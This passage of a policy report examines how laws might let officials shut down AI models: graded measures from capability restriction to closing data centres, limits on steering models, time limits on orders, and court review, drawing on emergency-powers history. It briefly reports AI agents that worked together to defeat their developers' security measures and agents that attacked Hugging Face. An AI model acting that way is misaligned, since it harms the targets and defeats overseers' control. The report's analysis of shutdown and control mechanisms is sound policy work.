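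The freeze may still have been the right decision. The savers faced a real danger, and a few hours could have mattered. This episode is the best argument for a loose trigger, because the Treasury could act even though Parliament had not foreseen the collapse of an Icelandic internet bank. The freeze also wasn't clearly mandate creep, since the Act's wording had always covered such a case, even if few people thinking about terrorism in 2001 had imagined it.

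The choice of law itself caused harm. For a time the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and more than 80,000 people, about a quarter of Iceland's population, signed a petition objecting to the treatment of their country. The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009. If the trigger had covered only foreign banks likely to move money they owed to British savers, the Treasury could still have frozen Landsbanki's assets that morning, but not the carmaker's.

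## Limiting what can be ordered, and against whom

If a law allows officials to take "any necessary measure" once they have shown that there is an emergency, they can respond to a small but real danger with an order that ruins a company. A list of permitted measures is safer, but only if officials must use the mildest one that would work and can't use it against whomever they like.

### Six measures, from mildest to harshest

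Restricting one capability is usually the mildest measure. The developer runs a smaller model, called a classifier, that reads requests and answers and blocks those about, say, growing a dangerous virus. Throttling limits how many requests customers can send, or how long an AI agent can work by itself. Suspending an account locks out one customer. Reverting means loading the weights of an earlier version, whose behaviour people already know. If none of these is enough, the developer can stop the model altogether, and if nobody can trust the developer's software to do that, the operator can close the data centre.

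| Measure | What it stops | What else it breaks | How an official could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict one capability | A known kind of harmful request | Legitimate work on the same subject, such as vaccine research | Ban a politically awkward subject |
| Throttle | Attacks that need thousands of attempts | Large customers' services at busy times | Make a service just bad enough that customers leave |
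| Suspend accounts | A known attacker, until they open another account | Work by everyone who shares the account, perhaps a whole hospital | Silence a newspaper or a campaign |
| Revert to an earlier model | A danger that is new in the latest version | Products that need the newer features | Put a company months behind its rivals |
| Stop a model | All use of it, except through published or stolen copies | Every product built on it | Cut off most of a critic's revenue |
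| Close a data centre | Everything running there, including systems that ignore software commands | Other tenants' websites and records | Take a critic offline who rents space in the same building |

This ranking is approximate. Throttling does less damage than a shutdown, but it is easier to hide, because customers blame the company for the slow service. A classifier can also do more damage than it seems to. If it wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless requests, and the model receives 100 million harmless requests a day, it blocks half a million of them daily.

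Officials should compare each measure with the next milder one as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a model has an 18 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected cost of doing nothing is $1.8 billion. Stopping the model would cost its users $1.5 billion and prevent 95 per cent of the harm, for a total expected cost of $1.59 billion, slightly less than doing nothing. Restricting the dangerous capability would cost $50 million and prevent 80 per cent of the harm, for a total of $410 million. Stopping the model would be better than restricting it only if the chance of harm were above about 97 per cent, or above about 5 per cent if the possible harm were $200 billion.

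A law can require officials to make this comparison, but a bare statement that they did proves little, as Hegseth's statement in the Anthropic case showed. The order should name the next milder measure and give the evidence that it failed or would fail.

### Stopping a system and steering it

Officials steer an AI system when they change its answers, take its weights or direct how people use it. A power to steer a system is more useful to an abuser than a power to stop it, because stopping it only denies it to others, while steering lets the abuser use it.

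If a minister shuts down a chatbot with forty million users just before an election, everyone notices and journalists ask why. Abuse could be harder to notice if the minister can instead dictate the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation and that users don't normally see. The chatbot could keep running and tell people that the opposition's budget is illegal. Because each user would see only their own conversation, it might take weeks for anyone to spot the pattern.

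Taking a model's weights is also harder to undo than shutting it down. A suspended model can return when the order lapses, but nobody can prove that a ministry has deleted its copy of the weights. The ministry's engineers could also train that copy to stop refusing certain requests. In February, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to steer a model, since it wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

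Governments may sometimes have good reasons to steer a model. During a cyberattack, for example, officials might want a developer to use its best model to look for the flaw that the attackers are using. Most developers would probably agree to help. A shutdown law doesn't need to include a power to compel the others, which a legislature can debate separately if it wants one.

The line between restricting a model and dictating its answers is blurry, because even restricting a capability changes what the model says. A workable rule is that an order may require a model to refuse but may not dictate what it says instead. Each refusal should include a notice that a government order caused it. Officials should also be able to order a rollback only to a version that the developer has already released. Otherwise, they could commission a new model to their own taste and call it a safe version.

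Officials can also use a shutdown order as a bargaining tool to influence a developer's other decisions. For example, they can offer to lift the order if the developer drops a contract term or hands over some data. The FRONTIER Act would require every order to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, which would at least put these demands in writing. A stronger rule would void any condition unrelated to the danger named in the order.

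The technology doesn't enforce the distinction. Barnett points out that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. One option he describes, if catastrophically dangerous models existed, is to verify that chips run only approved models. This could keep a dangerous model from running, but whoever kept the list would also decide which models everyone else may use.

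### Orders against named users

If a gang is running an attack through twelve accounts, those accounts can be suspended without interrupting service for millions of other customers. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a clause on suspending accounts. A law without one might force officials to stop a whole model because of a few people.

The people affected by such an order are the least able to resist it. A local newspaper that loses the AI tool it uses to search council records may receive only a notice that it broke the terms of service, and never learn that an official was involved.

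Officials who order a developer to suspend an account should have to identify it by what its user did, such as sending malicious code to a particular server on a particular day. The developer can check that against its logs before acting, but it can't check a claim that someone is dangerous. The user should learn within a day or so that the government ordered the suspension, unless a judge agrees that telling them would help an attack succeed.

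An order against a *person* is worse than one against an account, because the developer can't enforce it without knowing who its customers are. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, similarly argued in *d/acc* that the law should preferably hold users liable for harm, because placing liability further from the user might lead companies to check identities and monitor customers, or to collude with governments in secretly restricting people. Regular orders against named people would push companies toward the same practices.

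### Orders against one company when its rivals carry the same risk

According to Anthropic, the flaw that led to the June order also existed in its rivals' models. Suppose a model accounts for 30 per cent of harmful use across the industry, and nine in ten of its attackers would switch to a rival model if it were shut down. Shutting it down would reduce harmful use by 3 per cent, and its developer would lose all the revenue from it.

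Some emergencies involve only one company, so the law can't require every order to cover every company. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, stopping Google's models would have achieved nothing. But the law can require officials to treat similar cases alike. They could act against the first model immediately, run the same test on its closest competitors within a week, and then either issue matching orders or publish their reasons for not doing so. Competitors would also have a strong reason to check the evidence for the order, when they might otherwise benefit from it and say nothing. The drawback is that a determined official might stop five models to hurt one company.

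Another government can also check a claim against a single company. In late March, about four weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the California governor's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) directed the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of this kind. If the officer finds one improper, state departments receive guidance so they can easily keep buying from the company. The review can't restore a federal contract, and California has its own reasons to side with local companies. But a technical review by officials who don't answer to the president could be useful evidence in court.

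### California's plan

California may soon have its own power to shut down AI models. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security measures. Newsom then asked four outside experts to advise the state on how to ensure that someone could shut down a dangerous model. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the emergency services office, and Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

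Under the plan, the developer would normally act first. Every developer would need independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down its models, and developers of large systems would have to show that they can carry them out. The state's shutdown order is for companies that refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This is a good limit, because the developer usually knows the mildest measure that would work. But the California governor's summary mentions only "an emergency", not a refusal, so legislators would need to write that condition into the law.

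The report proposes containment in layers, including action against particular accounts, so the state would not have to begin by stopping a whole model. It also gives utilities a role, since cutting a data centre's electricity could help if a developer had lost control of its own software. Given the legal obstacles that Colgan and colleagues found, California would need to change the law on electricity supply and say what happens to the data centre's other tenants.

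Orders would take effect before a court reviews them. This is clearly right when an AI system is attacking hospitals, but it also means that a company with a good defence loses its customers before it can argue its case. The choice among the layers is therefore especially important. An unjustified three-day suspension of twelve accounts does much less damage than an unjustified three-day shutdown of a model that thousands of businesses use.

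The most unusual proposal is a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". Lost Coast Outpost describes the recommendation more broadly, as limits on using AI to design AI. Under the narrower description, a company could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each design, while the broader one might cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code.

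Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, so the state could express the cap as a number and apply it to everyone. Officials could still use a general cap to target one company. If they know that four developers use 10 per cent of their computing power this way and a fifth uses 25 per cent, a cap of 20 per cent would restrict only the fifth developer. The state should therefore have to explain why the danger begins at the number it chose.

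Other recommendations would give officials better evidence for an order. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protections would also cover contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, which now hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. If the state both licensed and assigned auditors, some of that pressure would come from the state instead.

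California's order could matter far outside the state, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, by Governor Newsom's count. Political suspicion would be hard to avoid, because Newsom, who leaves office in January, will probably run for president and released the plan with an attack on President Trump. The same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A state that is suing a company could use a shutdown order to pressure it, so the lawyers running a lawsuit should have no part in the decision. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

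### Buterin's switch for every chip at once

All these rules work only if officials obey them or someone makes them obey. Buterin proposed a device that would make it physically difficult to use emergency powers selectively. He would rather rely on liability, but if he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

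Buterin's proposal uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Manufacturers would put a secure component in every industrial AI chip, and the chip would keep running only if it received fresh signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Because the same signatures would work on every chip, the three bodies could shut down all the chips but not just one company's. Consumer hardware would be exempt, because Buterin didn't want kill switches in people's laptops.

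The proposal also does unusually well at separating the power to stop a chip from the power to control what it runs. The chip only has to check the signatures, so the bodies wouldn't need to know what it is running, let alone change it.

#### Collusion

To switch off a single company's chips, the three bodies would need help from whoever designs or makes them. A manufacturer could secretly build in an exception for certain serial numbers, so inspectors would have to take apart a sample of chips to check.

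Governments could defeat the scheme more easily by exempting themselves. Buterin pointed out that governments by default exempt their militaries and companies that cooperate closely with them from safety rules. With such an exemption, a favoured company could keep running its models in a military data centre while its competitors' chips stood idle.

Buterin has since criticised a plan for one supposedly safe company to gain a decisive lead and halt its rivals' work worldwide. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he argued that if several companies tried this, each would see the others as a threat and they would end up in an arms race. A company with that ambition would lobby hard for a military exemption.

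Requiring all three signatures also creates a risk of blackmail, because any one body could stop every chip by refusing to sign, or threaten to refuse until it got what it wanted.

#### Error and cost

A body might also fail to sign by accident, perhaps after a cyberattack or a lost key. If each body has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing any week, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one accidental worldwide stop in a year is about 14 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut this to about 0.02 per cent and make blackmail harder. But two bodies would then have to refuse before anything stopped, so the switch would be less likely to work in a real emergency.

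The chips would cost developers little until someone used the switch, but using it would be very expensive. Suppose that needlessly stopping one model costs $1 billion and needlessly stopping the world's industrial AI chips costs $500 billion. If either would prevent a net $50 billion of harm, the formula from the beginning of this report justifies stopping the model once the chance of danger reaches 2 per cent, but stopping the chips only once it reaches 91 per cent. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the threshold for the chips falls to about 5 per cent. So the switch might be worth having against a catastrophe, but using it against something like the Hugging Face attack would make no sense.

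The component would also take years to install. Chips already in use don't have it, and Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips before restrictions begin. No country would want to give its rivals a veto over its data centres unless they accepted the same veto over theirs.

Legislators can apply the principle without the hardware. An agency could remove developers' names from test results before giving them to the holder of the emergency power, who could then set one limit for every model. There are only about five frontier developers, so the holder might guess which result belongs to whom, but would still have to apply the same limit to friends and critics.

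### Measures the law doesn't name

A list of permitted measures is useful only if courts stop officials from adding to it. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of America's steel mills and keep them running, because a strike was about to begin. No statute authorised this. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power when it wrote its main law on strikes in 1947. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures, but the government complained that its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

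The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. This suggests that legislators who want to let officials stop AI models but not take their weights should explicitly prohibit taking the weights in the statute, because a president can exploit silence more easily than a prohibition.

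In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the president did rely on a statute. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. The Court held 6–3 that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the Act's long list of powers doesn't mention tariffs, and that no earlier president had used the Act to impose them.

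Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the Act lets the president block imports completely, so it would be strange if he couldn't take the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that a tariff is a different kind of power because it raises money. By the same reasoning, a power to stop an AI model wouldn't include a power to steer it, since steering also gives the government something it didn't have before. But courts might doubt that a power to stop a model includes a power to throttle it. A statute that names only shutdown could therefore lead a cautious official to choose the harshest measure, which is another reason to list the milder ones.

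AI companies shouldn't rely too heavily on either case. Three of the six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority also relied on a doctrine that Congress must speak clearly when it hands over a power of vast economic importance, and an order against one chatbot might not be important enough for that doctrine to apply. Both rulings came late. A trial judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, but the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court's decision, 55 days after the seizure. Importers paid the tariffs for about a year, and Trump announced a new 10 per cent tariff under another trade law on the day he lost.

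Courts can also do little if the statute's list is open-ended. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a law whose list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate". If the list of measures in an AI law ended with "or other appropriate action", officials could argue that it covered almost any order.

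## Setting time limits

A shutdown order may become unnecessary within months if the developer fixes the fault. A time limit makes officials reconsider the order on a set date. But governments have kept many states of emergency in force for years after their causes disappeared, even though most had time limits.

### Why emergencies outlast their causes

Suppose that renewing an order to keep a model offline for another month would cost its users $200 million, and that lifting the order carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack. The expected harm from lifting it is $50 million, so the official in charge should lift it. But that official would probably lose their job after an attack and would lose nothing by renewing the order, so they have good personal reasons to renew it, even if the chance of an attack were only 0.05 per cent.

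On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said on television that France's state of emergency would end on 26 July. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency by six months. The emergency powers had been in force during the attack and hadn't prevented it, but few politicians wanted to make that argument at the time.

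Agencies also come to rely on emergency powers. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on the first day of his second term and renewed it in January 2026 without further explanation. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that federal agencies were by then using it to keep coal plants from retiring and to cut back environmental reviews. Ending the emergency would have meant redoing that work under ordinary law.

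Once an emergency has been renewed enough times, officials need little reason to renew it again. On 3 November 2026, Trump extended an emergency over Iran that President Jimmy Carter had declared in 1979, during the hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the extension in one sentence, on the grounds that relations "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981. Those reasons are true, but they will probably still be true next November and could be used to justify another renewal.

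### Orders, declarations and statutes

A time limit can apply to a single order, to a declared emergency, or to the statute that creates the power. An order affects one model, while a declaration typically makes a set of powers available, so officials can issue new orders for as long as it lasts. In the United States, a declaration of national emergency gives the president access to nearly 100 statutory powers, by Diamond's count. An AI law can avoid this by not creating a general "AI emergency", so that officials have to justify every order separately.

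Sunset clauses on statutes have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two, along with a provision added later, until all three lapsed in March 2020 because the two chambers and the president couldn't agree.

Officials can also turn to a worse law when a statute lapses. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six national emergencies to keep export controls in place after the statute authorizing them had expired. The last of these emergencies was still in force this summer, although Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018.

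Something similar could happen with the FRONTIER Act, which would stop officials from using other laws against an imminent catastrophic risk. If the whole Act expired, so would that restriction, leaving officials with older powers that have fewer safeguards. Congress could let the shutdown power expire and keep the restriction, but then the government might have no power to act in a real emergency. Reviewing the statute on a fixed schedule, perhaps every four years, seems safer than letting it expire automatically. Individual orders can still expire automatically, because the government would keep its power to act in the next emergency.

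### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s a US Senate committee began to study what would happen if Congress ended the emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts that the committee found three more emergencies still in force, including one over a 1970 postal strike that had lasted about a week. The committee also found some 470 legal provisions giving the executive extra powers in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021).

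Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Every six months, each chamber must "meet to consider a vote" on whether to end it. The Act's strongest check allowed simple majorities in both chambers to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature.

That check lasted seven years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a similar check in immigration law. The Attorney General had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the country, and the House of Representatives had voted to overrule him. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a law, which means sending it to the president to sign or veto. The same reasoning applied to the National Emergencies Act.

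In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Before *Chadha*, 51 senators and a majority of the House could end an emergency, but now a president who wants to keep one needs the support of only 34 senators. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, wrongly argued that it made little practical difference, because Congress and a president who disagreed would be at an impasse either way.

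Trump's first emergency on the Mexican border shows how much time limits matter. In 2019 the House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate agreed by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's second vote, 248–181, was well short of the two thirds needed to override him. Congress tried again that autumn and failed in the same way. By February 2025 members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

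#### Deadlines without consequences

The six-month reviews required by the National Emergencies Act failed even without a presidential veto. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee held two in 1980, over Iran, but found no public record of another discussion about ending an emergency until 2005. The Act attached no consequence to missing the deadline, so emergencies continued when Congress missed it.

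The Act also gives a committee 15 days to report on a resolution to end an emergency and the full chamber three more days to vote. But each chamber controls its own procedure and can suspend these deadlines. The House did so in June 2021 for a resolution against the Covid emergency. Its sponsor introduced an identical one two days later, and the House then suspended the deadlines for every resolution of that kind. In March 2025 the House voted that, for resolutions against certain tariffs, no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day.

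#### What is still in force

By 24 June 2026, presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). (The figure of 71 given earlier comes from an older count.) They had declared or renewed 47 of these in the previous twelve months:

| When the president declared it | Number declared or renewed in the past year |
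|---|---|
| 1979–2001 | 10 |
| 2002–2010 | 6 |
| 2011–2020 | 16 |
| 2021–2024 | 8 |
| 2025–June 2026 | 7 |

According to the dates in the Brennan Center for Justice's list, 31 emergencies were in force at the start of February 2019. Their median age was eleven years. One of the ten oldest followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Trump has since renewed it for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

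Most of this total comes from renewals. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025). If each had lapsed after a year, about two would usually have been in force at a time.

Many of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress probably approves of, so an old emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. But some now have little to do with their original purpose. President George W. Bush declared one in 2003 to protect Iraqi government funds from lawsuits. President Obama ended that protection in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May.

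Automatic expiry sometimes works. Nobody seems to have renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency or a 2020 emergency over critical minerals, so both lapsed. But in early 2018, Trump renewed a second Iran emergency, from 1995, two months late. The Brennan Center calls this a technical lapse, and the renewal notice continued the emergency as if it had never lapsed. A law with automatic expiry should therefore state that a late renewal has no effect.

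#### Requiring Congress to approve

Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents have tried to turn these powers into "blank checks". The most common reform proposal is to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. Under H.R. 3908, a bill before the U.S. Congress, a declaration would end after 20 session days unless Congress had passed a law approving it. To keep an emergency in force, a president would then need a majority in both chambers, rather than the third of one chamber that is enough today.

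Requiring congressional approval might change less than its supporters hope. The Congressional Budget Office studied a similar bill in 2019 and expected Congress to approve most declarations (Federation of American Scientists, 2019), though it thought presidents might declare fewer or shorter emergencies. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the watchdog group POGO, proposes that each renewal come with a report on how the president used the powers over the past year. This would provide better evidence and be harder to write than a one-sentence justification, such as the one about Iran.

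### France, 2015–17

France already had the rule that American reformers want. A 1955 law, passed during the Algerian War, lets the government declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and only parliament can extend it. President François Hollande declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, when terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years.

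France's state of emergency let police search homes without a judge's warrant and let the interior minister put people under house arrest. By December 2016 police had made more than 4,000 searches. A committee of the National Assembly counted about 60 that led to terrorism-related proceedings. About 20 of these, or roughly one search in 200, were for terrorist conspiracy, and most of the others were for offences such as glorifying terrorism. The searches also turned up several hundred weapons and may have disrupted plots that never reached a court. But police made most of the searches in the first three months, after which anyone with something to hide had been warned, so these benefits were a reasonable argument for the first extension of the emergency but a poor one for the sixth.

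Within two weeks of declaring the emergency, the government was also using the powers on people who had nothing to do with terrorism, an example of mandate creep. In late November 2015 it put 24 climate activists under house arrest before the UN climate conference in Paris. It argued that violent protests would distract police from the terrorist threat, and France's highest administrative court accepted this. In 2016 and 2017, local officials used the emergency to ban hundreds of people from demonstrations, mostly protests against a new labour law.

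France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, partly because the government no longer needed it. A new counter-terrorism law had just put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, including searches, which now needed a judge's approval, and restrictions on where suspects could go. These provisions were also due to expire, at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

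### Ackerman's escalator

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which extending an emergency would require increasingly large majorities in Congress, up to 80 per cent. The president could act alone for a week, or for two if Congress was not in session. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every further two months 80 per cent.

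A government with a comfortable majority can always win an ordinary vote, as Hungary's did, but it needs the opposition's help once the threshold for extending an emergency rises to 70 or 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, 21 US senators could end an emergency by voting against its extension. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires 60 per cent for every extension after the first. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman later wrote that he wanted to prevent the "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights".

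France offers a rough test. These are the votes in the National Assembly, with Ackerman's thresholds applied in order:

| Vote | For and against | Share in favour | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551–6 | 99% | Over 50% |
| February 2016 | 212–31 | 87% | 60% |
| May 2016 | 46–20 | 69.7% | 70% |
| July 2016 | 489–26 | 95% | 80% |
| December 2016 | 288–32 | 90% | 80% |
| July 2017 | 137–13 | 91% | 80% |

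The third extension would have failed by a fraction of a percentage point. That may not mean much, because fewer than 70 of the 577 members voted, and the government would have brought more of its supporters if it had needed them. Even if the emergency had ended in May, Hollande would surely have declared another after the Nice attack, and the thresholds would have reset to their lowest level. All the later extensions would have passed easily, since opposition politicians were also afraid of being blamed.

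The escalator could also end emergency powers that are still needed. A fifth of the legislature could demand something unrelated for its votes, and a long war or epidemic doesn't become less dangerous because six months have passed. Tribe and Gudridge raised a more basic objection in their reply, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They distrusted a separate constitutional regime for emergencies and wanted the ordinary Constitution to keep governing what officials do in a crisis.

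Bruce Ackerman proposes requiring a larger legislative majority each time emergency powers are renewed. This suits a national emergency better than an order against one AI model, which few legislators could assess in a weekend. But his principle that each renewal should be harder to get still applies to such an order if the government must meet a higher standard of proof each time. Nobody has much evidence in the first hours, but after three weeks the government has had time to gather it. If the evidence is still weak by then, the danger may never have been real.

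### A timetable for a shutdown order

The timetable below assumes an American law in which the Commerce Secretary holds the power. All times run from the Secretary's signature and include nights and weekends. Nobody can renew an order more than a day before it expires, which rules out the kind of open-ended advance approval that Hungary's parliament gave in 2020.

| Deadline | Who must act | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
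|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The Secretary signs | Reasonable grounds, in writing: what the model did, why a hearing would come too late, why the next milder measure would fail | There is no order |
| 6 hours | A second official who took no part in the investigation | The same file, and a call with the developer's engineers | The order lapses |
| 48 hours | A federal judge | Logs or test results showing that the basic facts are more likely true than not | The order lapses, after one 12-hour extension if the government applied on time |
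| 7 days | The judge, after hearing both sides | A repeat of the original test by someone outside the agency, and results for the closest rival models | The order lapses |
| 21 days | The judge again | Clear and convincing proof that the fault remains, from a new test of the current version | The order lapses |
| 45 days | Nobody can renew | Any further restriction must go through ordinary procedure | The order ends |

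Suppose that testers find on a Friday evening that a popular model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that the developer's filter doesn't block them. The Secretary signs the order at 10 p.m. and the developer stops the model. A second official has until 4 a.m. on Saturday to read the file and countersign. The judge has until 10 p.m. on Sunday. By the following Friday, an outside laboratory has repeated the test and the developer has had its hearing. Two weeks later, the laboratory runs the same requests on a repaired version, which refuses them all. The order then lapses, so no one has to take the blame for lifting it.

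The second signature comes after the model has stopped, so it doesn't delay the shutdown. The 12-hour extension is meant to prevent a real danger from returning just because a judge is delayed. The government can use it only once per order.

An example with made-up but plausible numbers shows how the renewals could shorten abusive orders. Suppose the second official blocks 40 per cent of abusive orders, the judge stops a quarter of the rest at 48 hours, and each later hearing stops four fifths of those that remain. An abusive order would then last about five days on average, compared with 45 if it ran to the end.

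Each renewal can also end a justified order by mistake. If the chances of this at the four renewals are 1, 2, 5 and 5 per cent, about one justified order in eight will end too early, allowing a real danger to return. This risk is serious, and it's a reason not to add a fifth and sixth renewal just because they look careful. If the possible harm is catastrophic, a legislature might drop the 21-day renewal, though it would then have to accept longer abuses.

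### If the danger outlasts the deadline

One objection is that engineers may not be able to repair a model in 45 days. Retraining it could take months, and some faults may have no known fix. If the order expires before the model is repaired, the model goes back online while it is still dangerous.

This objection doesn't apply to the earlier deadlines, because at seven and 21 days the government needs only a new test, which may take an afternoon, and not a finished repair. If the model still gives out the virus instructions, the test will show it, and the judge can renew the order on the same facts. Delaying the repair won't help the developer either, because an unrepaired model will fail again. If the developer withholds the access that the testers need, the clock should stop until it cooperates.

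The 45-day limit is harder to defend. It is safe only if the oversight body has an ordinary power to restrict a model for longer, such as suspending a licence after a full hearing, and can finish that hearing within the 45 days. Without such a power, legislators should let the judge keep renewing the order every 30 days, on the same high standard of proof. Repeated renewals could make the emergency permanent, but monthly review of new test results by a judge is a better check than letting a president extend an emergency each year with a one-sentence notice.

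If nobody can ever make a model safe, the situation is no longer an emergency in any useful sense. A legislature should then decide whether anyone may run such a model, using a general law that covers every developer.

### Fresh orders that restart the clock

The opposite risk is that officials let an order expire and sign another. If the law allows this, nine 45-day orders in a row would keep a model offline for more than a year, and each would comply with the time limit.

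The Indian state of Bihar got around the time limit on temporary laws for years. India's constitution lets a state governor make these laws, called ordinances, when the legislature isn't sitting, and they lapse six weeks after it meets again. Between 1967 and 1981, Bihar's governors issued 256 ordinances and reissued them each time they were about to lapse, keeping some in force for as long as 14 years. By the time India's Supreme Court called the practice a fraud on the constitution in 1986, Bihar had been governing this way for almost two decades.

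An AI law should prevent governments from restarting the time limit by issuing a new order, rather than leave courts to catch the practice. It could count all the days a model is under emergency restriction within a year towards a single limit, and treat a new version as the same model if it has the same fault. The count for a second order over that fault would then continue from where the first order ended. Under a 45-day limit, if the first order ended on day 30, the government would have 15 days left and would need a judge's approval before the new order took effect.

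Officials could get around a time limit by citing a different danger in each order, such as cyberattacks in January and biological weapons in March. Sometimes the second danger will be real, so the law can't forbid another order, but it could require a judge to approve any second emergency order against the same developer within a year before it takes effect. In a real emergency, this would delay the order by a few hours. The rule should also count restrictions under other laws as emergency orders. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could let a shutdown order lapse and send the company an export-control letter the next day.

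## Arranging review by courts and legislatures

Requiring a judge to confirm a shutdown order within 48 hours protects a company only if the judge can see the evidence, understand it and feel free to disagree with the government. Judges reviewing emergency measures have often been unable to do at least one of these things. Legislatures face the same problems, and a government may also try to stop them from meeting.

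### Before the order, soon after it, or only after a lawsuit

| Timing of review | Delay | Who bears it | Is the order in force meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Hours or days before the model stops | The public, if the danger is real | No |
| Automatic, soon after | Usually one to seven days after the model stops | The developer and its users, if the danger isn't real | Yes, but it lapses unless a judge confirms it |
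| Only if someone sues | Weeks for a stay, often years for a final ruling | The developer and its users | Yes, unless a court grants a stay |

American surveillance law has an example of automatic review. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start intelligence surveillance without a court order, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance has to stop and the government generally can't use what it collected.

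Suppose an alarm about an AI model has an 18 per cent chance of being real. A real danger does $100 million of harm for every hour the model runs, and a needless shutdown costs users $2 million an hour. If judges always decide correctly, a 12-hour review before the shutdown order has an expected cost of $216 million, because a dangerous model might run for those 12 hours. A review that ends 48 hours after the order has an expected cost of about $79 million, because the shutdown might be needless. If the review is a lawsuit that takes 27 days, as Anthropic's first injunction did, the expected cost is about $1.06 billion.

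Review before the order is the cheapest of the three if a real danger does less than about $36 million of harm an hour. Waiting for review also does almost no harm when the danger begins on a known date, such as the planned release of a model's weights, because a judge can hear both sides before then.

### Companies that don't sue

A company that depends on the government might not sue it, even if the company would probably win. In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several large law firms, threatening their security clearances and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Nine others, most of which had not received an order, chose not to sue even though they had many litigators. They made deals with the White House instead and promised a combined $940 million of free legal work.

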